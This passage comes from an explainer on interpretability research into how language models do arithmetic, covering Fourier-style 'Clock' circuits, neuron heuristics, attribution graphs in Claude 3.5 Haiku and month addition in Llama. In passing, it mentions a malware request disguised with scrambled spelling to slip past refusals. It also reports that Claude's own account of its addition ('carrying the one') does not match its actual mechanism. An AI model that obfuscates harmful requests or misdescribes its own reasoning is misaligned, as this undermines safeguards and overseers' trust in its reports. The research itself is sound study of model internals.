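where $C$ is a matrix of fitted coefficients. To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it on a prompt with the wrong first number and patched in the fitted vector for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. A polynomial with as many terms managed only 3.09.

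The patching matters because Fourier peaks alone are weak evidence. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same peaks in every language model it examined, and even in a simple count of how often each number appears in text. An older kind of recurrent network had a stronger peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same data, yet a linear classifier did no better than chance at predicting a number's last digit from the recurrent network's embeddings.

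For example, suppose the values along one direction rise steadily from −100 to 100 over the numbers 0 to 999, with 1 added for even numbers and subtracted for odd ones. The Fourier transform of these values has a peak at period 2, but no cut-off along that direction separates even numbers from odd ones. Fu and colleagues say that several studies, including the work on the modulo-113 network, inferred too much from such peaks. That criticism of the modulo-113 work is too harsh, because Nanda and colleagues also removed the key frequencies and saw the network fail.

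Kantamneni and Tegmark traced addition through four stages in GPT-J. The first layers represent each number as a helix. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token. The MLP layers from 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert that into an answer. GPT-J still answers 80 per cent of the prompts correctly when all but about 1 per cent of the neurons are mean-ablated.

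Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that defines it. They suspect that the middle MLP layers use the trigonometric identities, but they have no direct evidence. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama than in the other two models.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and concluded that the models use no single algorithm for arithmetic. They used activation patching to find a circuit for each of the four basic operations, with an average faithfulness of 0.96. Each circuit consists of a few attention heads and most of the MLP layers, and about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers do most of the computation.

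They then plotted each of these neurons' responses on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. Many of the plots show simple patterns. One neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and its output weights raise the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, or when the answer leaves a particular remainder when divided by a given number. Software matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to rules like these.

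Each rule raises the logits of some candidate answers without determining the answer alone, and the right answer gets the most total support. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the prompts that rule covers fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent, and it fell less on other prompts. The prompts the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. The researchers had expected the model to make mistakes where too few rules applied.

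The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds whenever the sum leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 5 follows a heuristic in one account and is part of a wave with a period of 5 in the other. They differ on whether such neurons form an organised calculation, and neither study could settle that without tracing how the neurons connect.

### How an attribution graph is made

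Attribution graphs trace those connections, one prompt at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced them at Anthropic and make them as follows:

1. **Build a replacement model.** They train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. These features take the place of the MLP neurons. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.
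2. **Fit it to one prompt.** They run the original model on the prompt, then fix the attention proportions and the normalisation scaling at the values from that run. They also add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP layer, so that the output matches exactly.
3. **Compute the edges.** The effect of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is $a_s w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$. The weight $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every path from $s$ to $t$ that runs through the residual stream and the heads' OV matrices without passing through another feature.
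4. **Prune.** They estimate how much each node influences the answer through all its paths, and remove the weakest nodes and edges.
5. **Group and test.** They label the remaining features, merge similar ones by hand, and check the result by suppressing features in the original model.

For step 4, they ignore the signs of the edges and scale the edges entering each node so that they add up to 1. Suppose the answer gets three quarters of its input from feature X and a quarter from feature Y, while feature Z supplies half of X's input and all of Y's. Z's influence on the answer is then $0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.625$. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour, but the remaining graphs often have hundreds of nodes.

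Step 3 uses the path expansion that Elhage and colleagues applied to one-layer models, but with features in place of tokens. As with ordinary transcoders, the part of $w_{s\to t}$ that bypasses attention doesn't depend on the prompt.

Interference makes these fixed weights hard to interpret when all features are included. For example, many of the largest weights for a feature that promotes the names of games connect it to unrelated concepts. The weights became much easier to interpret when Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Most of the remaining connections made sense as arithmetic.

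The error terms ensure that the replacement model's output matches the original model's on the chosen prompt, but not that both models use the same mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

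Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). To add 36 + 59, the model uses two main paths at once. One path estimates the sum, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other handles the last digits, where a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates features for sums that end in 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so a rough estimate is enough to pick out 95.

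The intermediate features that respond to particular pairs are needed because of a limit on what one feature can compute. Before its non-linear function, a feature adds up an amount for each number, say $g(a)+h(b)$. The total for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 is then the same as the total for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4:

$$[g(1)+h(4)]+[g(2)+h(3)] = [g(1)+h(3)]+[g(2)+h(4)].$$

A feature that is active for both of the first two sums must therefore be active for at least one of the others, so it can't simply detect sums of 5. Neurons in the small addition networks have the same limitation. Those networks overcome it by adding the outputs of many neurons that each depend on more than the sum, whereas Claude's features resemble entries in a memorised addition table.

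Suppressing features in Claude mostly had the expected effects. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened, the size path barely changed, and the model answered 98, as it would if both numbers ended in 9. But suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning predicts, so the match for the 6 may be partly luck.

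The addition features also work outside arithmetic prompts. In a list of citations, the feature for 6 and 9 is active just before the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. When Claude was asked how it had added 36 and 59, however, its answer described carrying the one, as taught in school.

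These results support the heuristics account, though the heuristics also feed into one another. Ameisen and colleagues also see a rough version of the Clock in these results, since the last-digit path works modulo 10. But some important features, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, don't correspond to any wave. In related work, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for each digit position, supported by interventions.

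### Months, weekdays and ordinary sums

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. Such questions would be the natural place for a language model to use the small network's algorithm, since they are addition modulo 12. Earlier work had found that models arrange the months in a circle, but Llama-3.1-8B doesn't use this circle to calculate.

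The sum appears in layer 18 and can be patched from one prompt into another. Patching the sum from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60 per cent of such patches gave the predicted number or that number plus 100, and none gave a month. Patching the sum from "6+8=" into a month prompt made the model answer "February".

In this layer, 28 neurons, or 0.2 per cent of the total, do most of the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to directions in the residual stream that represent waves with the same period. Within a group, the neurons' outputs add up to a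 vector that points to the answer's position on the circle for that period.

This largely reconciles the two accounts for Llama, because a single neuron looks like a heuristic while a group of them computes the sum at one period. Llama's MLP layers are gated, so each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream. This multiplication could produce the products needed for the trigonometric identities. On the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one reading that depends mainly on the first number and another that depends mainly on the second. On plain addition, though, every neuron's readings mix both numbers, so the evidence is incomplete.

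| Step | One-layer network, modulo 113 | Larger language models |
|---|---|---|
| Representing numbers | circles only | circles, plus a direction for size |
| Choice of waves | a few frequencies that vary between training runs | periods that suit decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10 |
| Combining the numbers | attention and ReLU neurons produce products of waves | gated neurons in Llama; features for pairs of digits in Claude |
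| Finding the answer | waves agree only at the right answer | waves or heuristics agree, with help from estimates of size |
| Wrapping round | automatic | a separate, unexplained step after the sum |

Llama's circuit is clearly general, but the model is less reliable than *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, implies. The paper calls the circuit a truly general and reliable algorithm, and argues that finding it gives grounds to trust the model on new sums. Yet Llama gets only 82 per cent of the month questions right even when the offset is at most 12, and most of its errors occur when the answer passes the end of the year. When sums were patched from month questions that Llama had answered wrongly, they were correct 63 per cent of the time. Explaining the addition step therefore does little to predict whether the final answer will be right. Feucht and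 colleagues didn't study how the model converts sums to months, and they examined only one model.

### What the graphs leave out

Addition suits attribution graphs because attention does little beyond moving the two numbers to the last token. The method takes the attention proportions as given, so it can't explain tasks in which the main step is deciding where to attend. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with an induction prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but doesn't show why the model attended there. On this prompt, the graph explains less than the 2021 weight analysis of two-layer models did.

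Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. On some other prompts, error terms hide most of the calculation. For example, when a request for malware was disguised with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The graphs also show only active features, so they omit features whose suppression matters.

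Feature labels are another weak point. The team at first thought the feature for 6 and 9 detected sums ending in 5, because they judged it only from the text that activated it. They could correct the label because they could test the feature on all 10,000 sums, but nobody can test a feature related to refusing harmful requests on every relevant input.

Attention scores can be split much as MLP effects can. If the query and the key are each a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed this idea in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). The number of pairs makes this difficult, since 200 features at each of two positions make 40,000 pairs for a single head. Anthropic has released an open-source library for making attribution graphs, so others can test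 and extend the method.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a later Anthropic study, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku uses attention to decide when to start a new line in fixed-width text. It found that the model represents the number of characters so far on the line as a position on a curve that winds through a few dimensions. Attention heads twist this curve so that it lines up with the curve for the line width, which shows how much room is left. The model then compares the remaining room with the length of the next word.

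The team tested this with interventions, and also found strings of characters that disrupt the count and make the model break lines in the wrong place. As with addition, a large model represents a number as a position on a curve and calculates by transforming that representation. Nobody had first found the line-breaking algorithm in a small network, but researchers took from small-model work the habit of looking for such geometry and the use of the QK and OV matrices as tools.

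### The dispute over strategy

In early 2023, Nanda considered it an open question whether findings from small models would apply to larger ones. By the end of 2025, his team at Google DeepMind had stopped treating full reverse engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues propose starting from a problem that matters for safety, trying the simplest method first, and judging progress on a measurable task that stands in for the real problem.

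One reason was that complete explanations of large models still seemed far off after years of work. Another was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. In tests published earlier in 2025, classifiers built on autoencoder features were worse at detecting harmful requests than simple linear classifiers trained directly on the activations. Nanda and colleagues also argue that researchers can easily convince themselves they have understood something, and that a practical task with a clear measure of success guards against this.

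In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, argues for continuing this research. Gao compares full understanding to finding the cause of a bug instead of working around its symptoms. A method chosen because it works on today's test may fail on a different model, but someone who knows why a model behaves as it does can better predict what it will do in new conditions. Gao also argues that ambitious work does provide feedback, since researchers can measure whether circuits become smaller and whether they pass tests.

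Researchers have continued to publish work on both the pragmatic and ambitious approaches. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, published by Google DeepMind researchers in January 2026, describes classifiers that read Gemini's activations to detect misuse. Much of the paper is about keeping them accurate on very long prompts. Such a classifier can be useful without explaining how Gemini processes the request. Ambitious work from the same year includes the decomposition of a whole small language model's weights, the study of 28 neurons in Llama, and *AlgZoo*. Barez and colleagues list the two approaches among six directions for the field.

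The work on addition partly supports both sides. Several teams have spent years studying how models add two small numbers, and the explanation still has gaps, which supports Nanda's view of how much effort such work takes. But a practical test would not have revealed that Llama often finds the right sum and then names the wrong month. Researchers had to work out the intermediate steps to discover this, and they knew to look for waves because of the network that adds modulo 113.
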